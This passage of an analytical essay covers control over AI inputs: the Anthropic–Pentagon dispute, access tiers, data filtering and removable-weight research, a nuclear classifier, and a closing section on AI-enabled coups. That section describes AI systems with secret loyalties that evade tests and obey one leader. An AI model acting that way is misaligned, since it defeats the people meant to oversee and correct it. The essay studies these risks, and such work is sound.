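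Estimates of Iran's weaponisation time differ about tenfold. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the American Joint Chiefs, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need several months to build a weapon once it had the material. In June 2025 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave a range of a few months to a year. CNN reported the same month that American intelligence believed Iran was up to three years away from being able to build a weapon and deliver it to a target.

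The estimates differed partly because they were for different weapons. A crude device that a state could test or display takes less work than a reliable warhead small enough for a missile, which Mojtaba Khamenei reportedly wants. The estimates also depend on how much of AMAD's knowledge survived, and Netanyahu was trying to justify a war when he gave his.

Producing the material had become quick by then. Albright and colleagues wrote a week before the first strikes that Fordow could make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb within days. The bombing has made this stage slow again, at least for now. Iran would first have to recover the 60 per cent stock, which Ynet describes as buried at three sites under constant American and Israeli watch, and then enrich it in a plant that nobody has bombed. In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged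 facilities, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). He was speaking of the sites he knew about. The plant at Isfahan that inspectors never reached could shorten this stage considerably if it is intact and contains centrifuges.

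## 2017–2026: who holds AI's inputs and who turns AI to military use

In the weapons programmes described so far, governments decided which organisation did what, but nobody assigned the work in AI. Companies went into chip design, manufacturing, cloud computing or model training because each business looked profitable, and some now do more than one of these. Armed forces have mostly been customers for AI.

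### What goes into a model

To train a model, engineers run learning algorithms over very large amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips. People in the field call the chips and the data centres that house them "compute". Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model.

Sastry and colleagues, who argue for governing AI through its chips, rated AI's inputs and the finished model on four properties that make something easier to control.

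| | Easy to detect | Easy to withhold | Easy to measure | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled staff | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Sastry and colleagues admit that their focus on deep learning, which needs unusually large amounts of compute, tilts their analysis towards finding compute important. Still, the last row shows the main difficulty, which is that only a few organisations can train a leading model, but the resulting files are hard to trace.

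### Weights and enriched uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. By extension, a model's weights correspond to enriched uranium, the scarce product of a large and expensive plant, while algorithms and skilled staff correspond to design knowledge and workshop skill. Data fits less neatly because it is a raw material, like the uranium a plant processes, but some of it is also dangerous knowledge. Adapting a trained model for military use corresponds to weaponisation. Engineers may fine-tune the model (train it further for a narrower purpose), connect it to military networks and build targeting software around it.

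Model weights are expensive to produce, like enriched uranium, but they can be copied as easily as a weapon design, and the owner still has the original. A stolen bomb design is of limited use without fissile material, whereas published weights let a person with moderate expertise skip training, which takes far more compute than running a copy.

Inspectors would also lack a measure like the enrichment level, which separates ordinary reactor fuel from bomb material. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, but that figure measures the size of the training run, not its purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training from a data centre's power use, network traffic and chip activity with 95 per cent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested the software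 against operators who try to disguise their work. Even with perfect accuracy, it would show only that a customer was training a model, not whether that customer was a hospital or an army.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works commonly accept that AI is intangible, develops faster than nuclear technology and is mostly in private hands, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows past mistakes to avoid and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She also thinks it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

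Her argument is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't support copying nuclear institutions. Her selection also favours people who find the comparison useful, because she left out works that discussed it but didn't closely examine a nuclear case or theory, or didn't make recommendations for AI.

### Can anyone tell military AI from civilian AI?

In the preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) calls civilian and military AI research "completely inseparable". He argues that both use the same models, training methods and hardware, so any advance in one immediately advances the other. In his view, a government could not restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI, because they are "identical technologies with different deployment contexts". He considers nuclear technology more separable because power stations, unlike bombs, use low-enriched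 uranium.

He is largely right about research and training. Training a model to interpret satellite images for farmers gives it much of the ability required to interpret them for an air force. But civilian and military nuclear work were less clearly separated than he suggests. India's civilian and military reactors often had the same design, and the Watts Bar plant in the United States produces both tritium for warheads and electricity for sale.

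His claim is weaker for what happens after training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supplied the American government with a separate version called Claude Gov. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, describes the Defense Department's early use of "military-tuned" models. Somebody has to fine-tune such a model, install it on classified networks and connect it to other military systems. Each step requires contracts, money and staff, so a legislature or an auditor can find and question it.

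A foreign government could probably see very little of this. Hickey, cited by Hatz, draws on the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. He argues that countries will need technical ways to distinguish permitted AI systems from restricted ones before they can verify an agreement. No such method is in general use.

The military steps also cost much less than training a leading model. A state that already has the model is therefore rather like a state with a stock of highly enriched uranium, because most of the expensive work is done. Some military AI doesn't need a leading model. Sastry and colleagues warn that small specialised models could be dangerous yet use too little compute to be noticed.

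### How the market divided the work

Different companies in different countries dominate successive stages of chip production. The machines that print the most advanced chips took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips and had about 90 per cent of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020. Nvidia in the United States designed more than 90 per cent of the graphics processors sold to data centres, according to figures from 2021 and 2023 that Sastry and colleagues cite. A few large cloud companies rent out computers containing these chips, and laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models on them.

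By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, so a refusal by ASML would be much harder to get round than a refusal by any one of those manufacturers. The chip industry comes closer to independent control than any of the state programmes described earlier, because no single owner or government can order all of these companies to deliver.

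However, the companies make money by selling, so they have little reason to refuse a customer, and most of the important refusals have come from governments. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the controls extend to ASML's chipmaking machines. The restrictions give China a strong incentive to build its own supply chain. Ansari warns that the period in which a few firms dominate chip manufacturing may end before the technical means of using that dominance are ready.

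### Companies that own several stages

Some companies have combined stages of AI development and distribution that separate firms used to handle. Google designs its own AI chips, rents out computing through its cloud business and trains the Gemini models, though it still relies on outside manufacturers for the chips. SpaceX owns an AI laboratory and Cursor, a programming tool that was built around other laboratories' models. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, is buying Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish and download open models.

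The antitrust case for separating such businesses is that a company that owns a stage of production everyone needs can use it against competitors. A cloud company with its own laboratory could charge rival laboratories more, make them wait for scarce chips or learn their plans from their orders. The US government has forced such separations before. A 1906 law barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, and in 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies under a settlement with the government.

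The usual reply is that a single owner can be more efficient. Its engineers can design chips and models together, and it avoids adding one profit margin to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company sells all the computing and a separate laboratory sells the only model. Each unit of service costs 20 to supply, and at a price of *P* customers buy 100 − *P* units. The computing company makes the most profit by charging the laboratory 60 per unit, and the laboratory then charges customers 80 and sells 20 units. A single owner would charge 60 and sell 40, so both the owner and its customers would be better off.

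That result depends on the computing company having no competitors. If several cloud companies competed until they charged the laboratory only their cost of 20, the laboratory would charge 60 anyway, and the merger would save customers nothing. The example also leaves out rival laboratories, which may pay more or disappear.

Besides any effect on prices, a company that owns the chips, the cloud and the laboratory needs fewer people's consent to build and use a dangerous model. If it were forced to sell the laboratory, the laboratory would need computing from an outside supplier, which could refuse. But the refusal would have little effect if the laboratory could rent the same computing elsewhere, which competition makes more likely. Antitrust law therefore tends to produce several organisations with the full capability, but a veto works only if each of them lacks some part of it.

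*Public AI*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy website, proposes publicly funded computing, shared datasets and open models as an alternative to dependence on a few companies. It concedes that most public projects would still depend on commercial chips and cloud services. This could spread the benefits of AI more widely, but open models would also let more people use dangerous capabilities without permission.

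### Google and Project Maven

In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to use machine learning to find people and objects in drone footage. Google supplied technology and engineers. Thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and some resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

Sastry and colleagues cite the protest as an example of skilled staff withholding their labour. They add that in a 2019 survey, many AI researchers said they would probably join such activism if their employers asked them to do work they objected to. Unlike most workers at Oak Ridge in the 1940s, Google's employees were able to find out what the project was for, so they could object to it.

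Their protest changed Google's policy but did not stop Maven. Other contractors took over the work, most prominently the data company Palantir, and Maven grew into software that American commanders use to identify targets.

The laboratories later loosened their own rules. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policy in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. The Defense Department had already adopted Claude for various military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In the summer of 2025 the department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

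### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The dispute began over Claude's terms of use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 Anthropic rejected Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand to remove the two limits, according to an Al Jazeera report relayed by Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Al Jazeera also reported that American forces had used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

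According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth responded on 27 February and 3 March by declaring Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain and telling all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

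The department argues that it cannot depend on a supplier who may object during an operation. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms also excluded battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Other accounts list only two limits. Anthropic replied that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's powers, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

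The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Early ruling | For Anthropic, 26 March 2026 | Refused to pause the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Who can be a risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person", even without hostile intent |
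| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation in force, request for a rehearing pending |

In California, Judge Rita Lin called the evidence "slim." She found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority concluded the Department of War had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), says the judges were persuaded by evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the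 law required malicious intent.

The evidence of danger was fairly weak. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The judges considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology a "fundamental black box" at a hearing in May.

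This reasoning supports part of Dasdan's argument. A military customer can buy a separate version of a model and run it on its own network, but a civilian laboratory has still trained the model and decided what it should refuse. An army that wanted full control over those refusals would have to train its own model, and would need the compute, data and staff that it now gets from companies.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive, though three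 cases are not much to base a forecast on.

### Did the refusal work as a veto?

Anthropic kept its limits, and no court or official made it remove them. In that sense it controlled its own terms. But it could not block military AI, because the department could buy its competitors' models.

Switching took several months, and the department set 30 September, about seven months after the designation, as the deadline for ending all its work with Anthropic. It still had access to Claude in the meantime despite Anthropic's refusal, and CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had failed. By 20 November Michael was saying that the department did not use Claude for "war activities" or for the things that Anthropic refused to do, which leaves open whether it had stopped using Claude entirely.

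The veto model explains why the refusal had so little effect. In the earlier example, three holders of different necessary inputs, each refusing an improper order with probability 0.3, blocked it with probability 0.657. Competing laboratories supply roughly the same input, so the buyer fails only if all of them refuse. If four laboratories each refuse with probability 0.3, that happens with probability 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent. In general, *n* interchangeable suppliers that each refuse with probability *p* block an order with probability *p*ⁿ, which falls as more suppliers enter the market. Laboratories that acted together would have more influence, though competition law might prevent them from agreeing on terms.

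The designation may also make other companies less willing to refuse. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure that no court has tested. The government has traditionally used such powers against hostile or compromised suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* points out that the government could now use them against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Anthropic was large enough to survive the loss, and raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts would be at greater risk.

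But the department's remaining suppliers may not accept every use either. OpenAI said in principles published in July that its Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As written, these limits are close to the ones the department rejected from Anthropic. OpenAI also says that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", so the difference may lie in who decides whether a particular use breaks the limits. If the government decides, the limits depend on its own restraint, but if OpenAI can withdraw its model over a breach, the Pentagon has exchanged one supplier's conditions for another's. OpenAI's summary of its contracts does not make clear which arrangement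 applies.

A supplier has more bargaining power if its product is hard to replace. Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. In May, while the designation was in force, Michael said Mythos's ability to find and repair such weaknesses made it "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. Refusing to supply Mythos would presumably have mattered more than refusing to change Claude's ordinary terms, at least until a competitor caught up.

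### Access tiers

Developers have begun to use access tiers, which give the public a restricted model and selected users fuller capabilities. OpenAI has done this with the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic makes Claude Fable widely available and keeps Mythos for approved users.

On 1 December 2026 Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5.2 available on Amazon's cloud for American government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Only public-sector cyber security teams that pass Anthropic's verification programme and meet further conditions can use it there. Anthropic was therefore choosing which government teams could have its most powerful cyber model, although the Defense Department had excluded the company from its supply chain.

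Early results suggest why Anthropic wanted to choose who could use Mythos. Some participants in an earlier trial reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July. They counted these themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many the participants fixed. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, said one analyst using Mythos reviewed eight working systems in twelve days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. An attacker with the same access could presumably search for weaknesses just as quickly.

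Tiers work somewhat like the "black box" centrifuge plants, whose operators can use the machines without learning how to build them. A customer can use a model through a cloud service without receiving its weights. The developer can also watch for misuse and cut off the account at once, whereas a centrifuge plant keeps running for a while if its supplier objects.

Tiered access protects against misuse by customers but not by the developer. Unlike attempts to keep dangerous data out of training, it leaves the full capability in the weights. The company that holds the weights also writes the rules and approves the users, and it can change either. It can use the unrestricted model without anyone's approval. An outsider could prevent that only by holding something the company needed to run the model, such as part of the weights or the computing power.

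## 2024–2026: keeping dangerous data and skills out of general AI models

Access tiers limit who can use a dangerous skill, but the model still has it. Some developers and researchers have instead tried to build general models that lack the skill. They can leave material that teaches it out of training, or confine it to a removable part of the model. A government with secret knowledge can also help a company recognise dangerous questions without revealing that knowledge. How far each method divides control depends on who handles the dangerous data and who can restore the skill.

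### Filtering the training data

General models learn from very large collections of text, mostly from the web, including some scientific work with both peaceful and harmful uses. Data filtering removes chosen documents before training begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested it in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models from scratch, some on all of the text and some on a filtered version. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words.

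The filter had two stages. The first flagged any training document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. In the second, another program judged from each flagged document's content whether to remove it. More than 90 per cent of documents were not flagged, so filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. A stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8 to 9 per cent of the total, without the second check.

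To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

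Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted throughout the test of 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. The researchers concede that this is not much training in absolute terms, since each attempt took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, and note that producing the WMDP tests and data cost over $200,000. If they are right, filtering protects best when the dangerous material is hard to find elsewhere.

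Filtered models could still use information that someone gave them. The team wrote 1,000 questions and supplied each with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore use material it never learned, although a person with the same search engine could read that material too. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this weakness by keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connecting it only for trusted users. If another organisation owned the database and could refuse to connect it, that organisation would have independent control of one input.

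### Viral data and Evo 2

In 2025 the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, and its partners released Evo 2, a model of DNA. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, so that it would be of little use for work on human viruses. Other researchers later found that outsiders could partly undo this exclusion.

The developers could control their own training data but not the copies in public archives. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) makes this point about biological models in general, and quotes the researcher Jassi Pannu as saying that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky. Some developers make their best guess and voluntarily leave out viral data.

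Pannu and others want to restrict the data at its source. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) presented this proposal in *Science* after more than 100 researchers had endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of biological AI. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to how much the data could add to a model's most worrying capabilities, such as predicting which variants of a pandemic pathogen would spread more easily. Higher levels would carry tighter restrictions.

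With ordinary filtering, the developer has the data and chooses not to use it. Under this proposal, an archive could refuse to supply the data, which makes it a possible veto holder. Its veto would be weak for genomes that thousands of people have already downloaded, but stronger for new experimental results, because a developer refused them would need a laboratory, specialists and time to produce its own. A government that funded and directed the archive could still order it to release the data to government weapons scientists.

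*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the *Science* proposal with one that Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the charity that helped pay for the IAEA's fuel bank. Carter and Butchello propose tiered access to the biological AI tools themselves. A government could adopt both proposals, since restricting data limits who can build a dangerous tool and restricting tools limits who can use an existing one.

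### Training modules without sharing data

FlexOlmo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, lets organisations contribute to a shared model without giving anyone their data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed it for hospitals, banks and publishers that cannot share their records, but the method could also suit a biodefence laboratory. It works in five steps:

1. The organiser trains a general model on public text and gives every data owner a copy. This public model has 7 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens.
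2. Each owner adds a new module to its copy and trains only that module on its private data. The public part stays fixed, so that modules trained separately will still work together later.
3. The owner also produces a short numerical description of the kind of text its module suits.
4. The owners send in their modules and descriptions, and the organiser combines them. For each token, the finished model uses the descriptions to choose which modules to run.
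5. An owner who wants to withdraw has its module and description deleted, and nobody has to retrain the rest.

The full version combined the public model with seven modules and had 37 billion parameters, about 20 billion of them active at a time. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone and 47.6 for the best earlier way of combining separately trained models. When Shi and colleagues removed the module trained on news, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little.

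A module can still leak some of its owner's data. Shi and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 mathematical documents from the weights and recovered 1.6 per cent from the mathematics module alone and 0.7 per cent from the combined model. A model that had not been trained on the documents produced 0.1 per cent, because some text is easy to predict. A leak of 0.7 per cent may be acceptable to a publisher but not to a laboratory with a few very dangerous files. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data use a training method that mathematically limits what anyone can recover.

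FlexOlmo comes closer to independent control than filtering does, because the data never leaves its owner. But the institute filled every role in the experiment and used stand-ins for private data, so nobody has yet tested how real owners would behave. The right to withdraw is also limited. The model can switch between modules at every layer, so in practice whoever runs it needs a copy of each one. An owner that has handed over its module must trust the operator to delete it, and cannot recall it at all if the weights are public.

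### Weights that a developer can remove

Data filters miss some hazardous documents and remove some harmless ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that when the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98 per cent of hazardous documents, only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. At those rates, for every 10,000 hazardous documents, the filter would miss 200 and remove more than 12,000 harmless ones.

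Shilov and colleagues therefore kept the unwanted documents in training but confined what the model learned from them to a small reserved part of each layer of the network. When the model trained on a document labelled as biology, only the reserved weights changed. When it trained on a document clearly about something else, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. Documents without a clear label could change any weight. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

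They tested this on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, deleting the reserved weights removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did, even when the filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The method needed about 5 per cent more computing to reach the same general ability.

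The method was also less affected by labelling mistakes. In a smaller test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of it. The unlabelled Spanish had mostly changed the reserved weights, because the labelled Spanish had already made those weights the best part of the network at Spanish.

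*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. The paper's model had 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer could train the model once and offer up to 16 versions of it by switching modules on and off. Filtering the training data would require a separate training run for each version.

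Removing a subject's module did not remove all of the model's ability in that subject. With half of the training labels missing, the model without the module predicted text on the subject as well as an ordinary model did after 60 per cent of its training. Filtering removed less, leaving a model equal to an ordinary one after 85 per cent of its training. Much of the remaining ability is probably general skill with language. Roland and colleagues also warn that clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one.

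Removable weights let a developer remove a dangerous skill from a model, but the developer still has access to the skill, because it must collect the dangerous documents, train on them and hold the complete model before it can remove anything. A staff member who copied the complete weights would also have the skill. For a company that publishes its models, though, removing the weights before release would keep the skill from the public in much the same way as filtering.

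### How much retraining restores the skill?

The newest results, from November 2026, suggest that filtering alone is fragile. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the fifth of their training text with the most medical content. At regular intervals during training, they also used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. This suppression made the missing knowledge about twenty times harder to restore in their largest model.

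The table compares their results with the earlier ones. "Unlearning" means trying to remove a subject after the model has learned it.

| Experiment | Parameters | Subject removed | Further training text needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | Filtering held for all 305 million tokens tested |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 85–92 million tokens after filtering, 92 million with removable weights, 13 million after unlearning |
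| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 0.1 million tokens after filtering, 2.1 million with suppression, 0.15 million after unlearning |

The huge differences in the last column arise partly because the teams used different tests. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models questions, while the other two teams measured how well theirs predicted text. Glarou and Jaggi also retrained and tested their model on articles from the same medical database, so it may have recovered quickly in part because it got used to the style of journal articles. Medicine is also a broad subject, and a filtered model still learns a good deal about it from biology and everyday writing, so Glarou and Jaggi's result doesn't show that 0.1 million tokens would restore knowledge of weapons.

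In all three experiments, unlearning was easier to reverse than the methods used during training, but none found a permanent barrier. Even with suppression, restoring the medical knowledge took only about one ten-thousandth as much text as the original training. Suppression has the same organisational drawback as removable weights, because the developer must keep the dangerous documents and train on them.

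### A government list of nuclear warning signs

Companies find it particularly hard to judge whether an AI model's answers about nuclear weapons are dangerous, because the people best able to judge may not be allowed to explain their reasons. Anthropic said that the sensitivity of nuclear information made it hard for "a private company acting alone" to evaluate the risk, as quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). Anthropic worked on the problem with the NNSA, the agency responsible for American warheads.

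Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had already been examining for more than a year how to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). In August 2025 they announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes how they divided the work. The NNSA supplied a list of signs that a conversation might be dangerous. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, and the two tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts instead of customers' conversations. The NNSA then checked whether the classifier had judged the prompts correctly.

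The classifier was right on 96 per cent of 300 prompts, so it made about a dozen mistakes. Anthropic reported in *Nuclear safeguards for AI* that it was already using the classifier on Claude's traffic and that early results with real conversations were good.

A test of this size cannot show how often the classifier would flag innocent people. If half of the 300 prompts were harmless and the classifier flagged none of them, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 2 per cent. At that rate, a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects would produce 20,000 false alarms, probably far more than the number of real threats. Somebody would have to review the flags or accept that students and reactor engineers would sometimes be blocked.

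The arrangement resembles the one the colonel at Oak Ridge wanted in the 1940s, with Feynman providing the safety rules but not explaining the physics. Anthropic's engineers can apply the government's list but may not recognise kinds of dangerous questions that it does not cover. They depend on the NNSA to notice new kinds and update the list.

The division also restricts only Anthropic, which does not receive the classified knowledge. The government has that knowledge and can obtain the model, so it can combine them. The NNSA has no veto over Anthropic's releases, since the company runs the classifier and could switch it off. Whatever the model has learned stays in its weights, so the classifier would not help if someone stole them. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry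 body, so that other developers could build their own classifiers with the NNSA.

### Can a stronger model infer what is missing?

Filtering is much less useful if a capable model can work out the withheld material from everything else it has learned. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, gave an early sign of this problem when it picked up some French from short passages scattered through English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall this case and respond by filtering individual tokens as well as whole documents, again using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

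Larger models did not make up for the missing text. Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and the filtered ones fell further behind the unfiltered ones as size increased. The largest model trained with filtered tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to about a thirtyfold reduction in computing. Roland and colleagues also found that the gap widened with size, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still got better at medicine as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

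Today's leading models are much larger than the ones in these experiments, and they can reason through a problem in many steps and search the web, which the experiments did not test. The Nth Country Experiment is a reason for caution, because a strong enough model might derive a weapon design from general principles, as the physicists in that experiment did. No filter could remove those principles without ruining the model's knowledge of physics.

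Filtering should work better for facts that come only from experiments, because reasoning alone rarely replaces a measurement. Much of the practical skill that Soviet weapons specialists passed on by working together was never written down, so a model could not learn it from text, filtered or not. On present evidence, filtering probably delays people who download a modest open model and lack good data of their own. It is much less likely to stop a state or a leading laboratory, which could collect the data and train on it.

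### The cost to defensive research

People who make vaccines and track outbreaks need much of the same knowledge as an attacker. Evo 2's developers made their model less useful to attackers interested in human viruses, but also to laboratories trying to understand a new virus. Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical content out of training data slightly reduced performance in biology but did not affect other subjects. *Deep Ignorance* reports no loss in general ability, but its tests of common sense and school subjects would be unlikely to detect a loss of knowledge that virologists need.

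If a model's virology knowledge were in a removable module, a developer could publish the model without it and give approved laboratories the full version, without paying for a second training run. Somebody would still have to decide which laboratories to approve, and a small institute in a poor country might find it harder to qualify than a large American one.

Graded access to data raises the same problem in an emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists everywhere needed data on the virus quickly, just when that data was most sensitive. An archive that took months to approve each request could delay a vaccine. It would need an outbreak rule letting a named official open the relevant data within hours, but that official could then overrule the archive's refusal.

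## 2024–2026: dividing computing power and model weights among several holders

Filters, removable weights and access tiers restrict outsiders, but the people who run an AI laboratory can still use everything it has built. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this risk in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI. They conclude that a small group, or even one person, could seize control of a state, including an established democracy, by using AI systems that outperform top human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

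### Exclusive access

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and the plotters needed some soldiers to obey and others to stand aside. In the veto model, the soldiers' cooperation is a necessary input that they can refuse to supply. Davidson and colleagues think AI could remove this check. Armies and ministries might replace people with systems that obey one leader, developers might build in a secret loyalty that tests miss, or a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

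Exclusive access could develop gradually and for respectable reasons. Training costs may rise until only a few laboratories can afford them, and a government may then merge those laboratories into one national project. Inside the leading project, managers would stop ordinary staff from using the AI's most dangerous skills, while a chief executive or head of state could demand an exemption. If AI also replaced the researchers, few employees would be left who knew what the newest model could do.

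This is a forecast about AI far more capable than the models of April 2025, and no coup of this kind has happened. The access tiers that OpenAI and Anthropic now use fit the prediction that developers will restrict dangerous skills, but are not evidence that executives have kept those skills for themselves.

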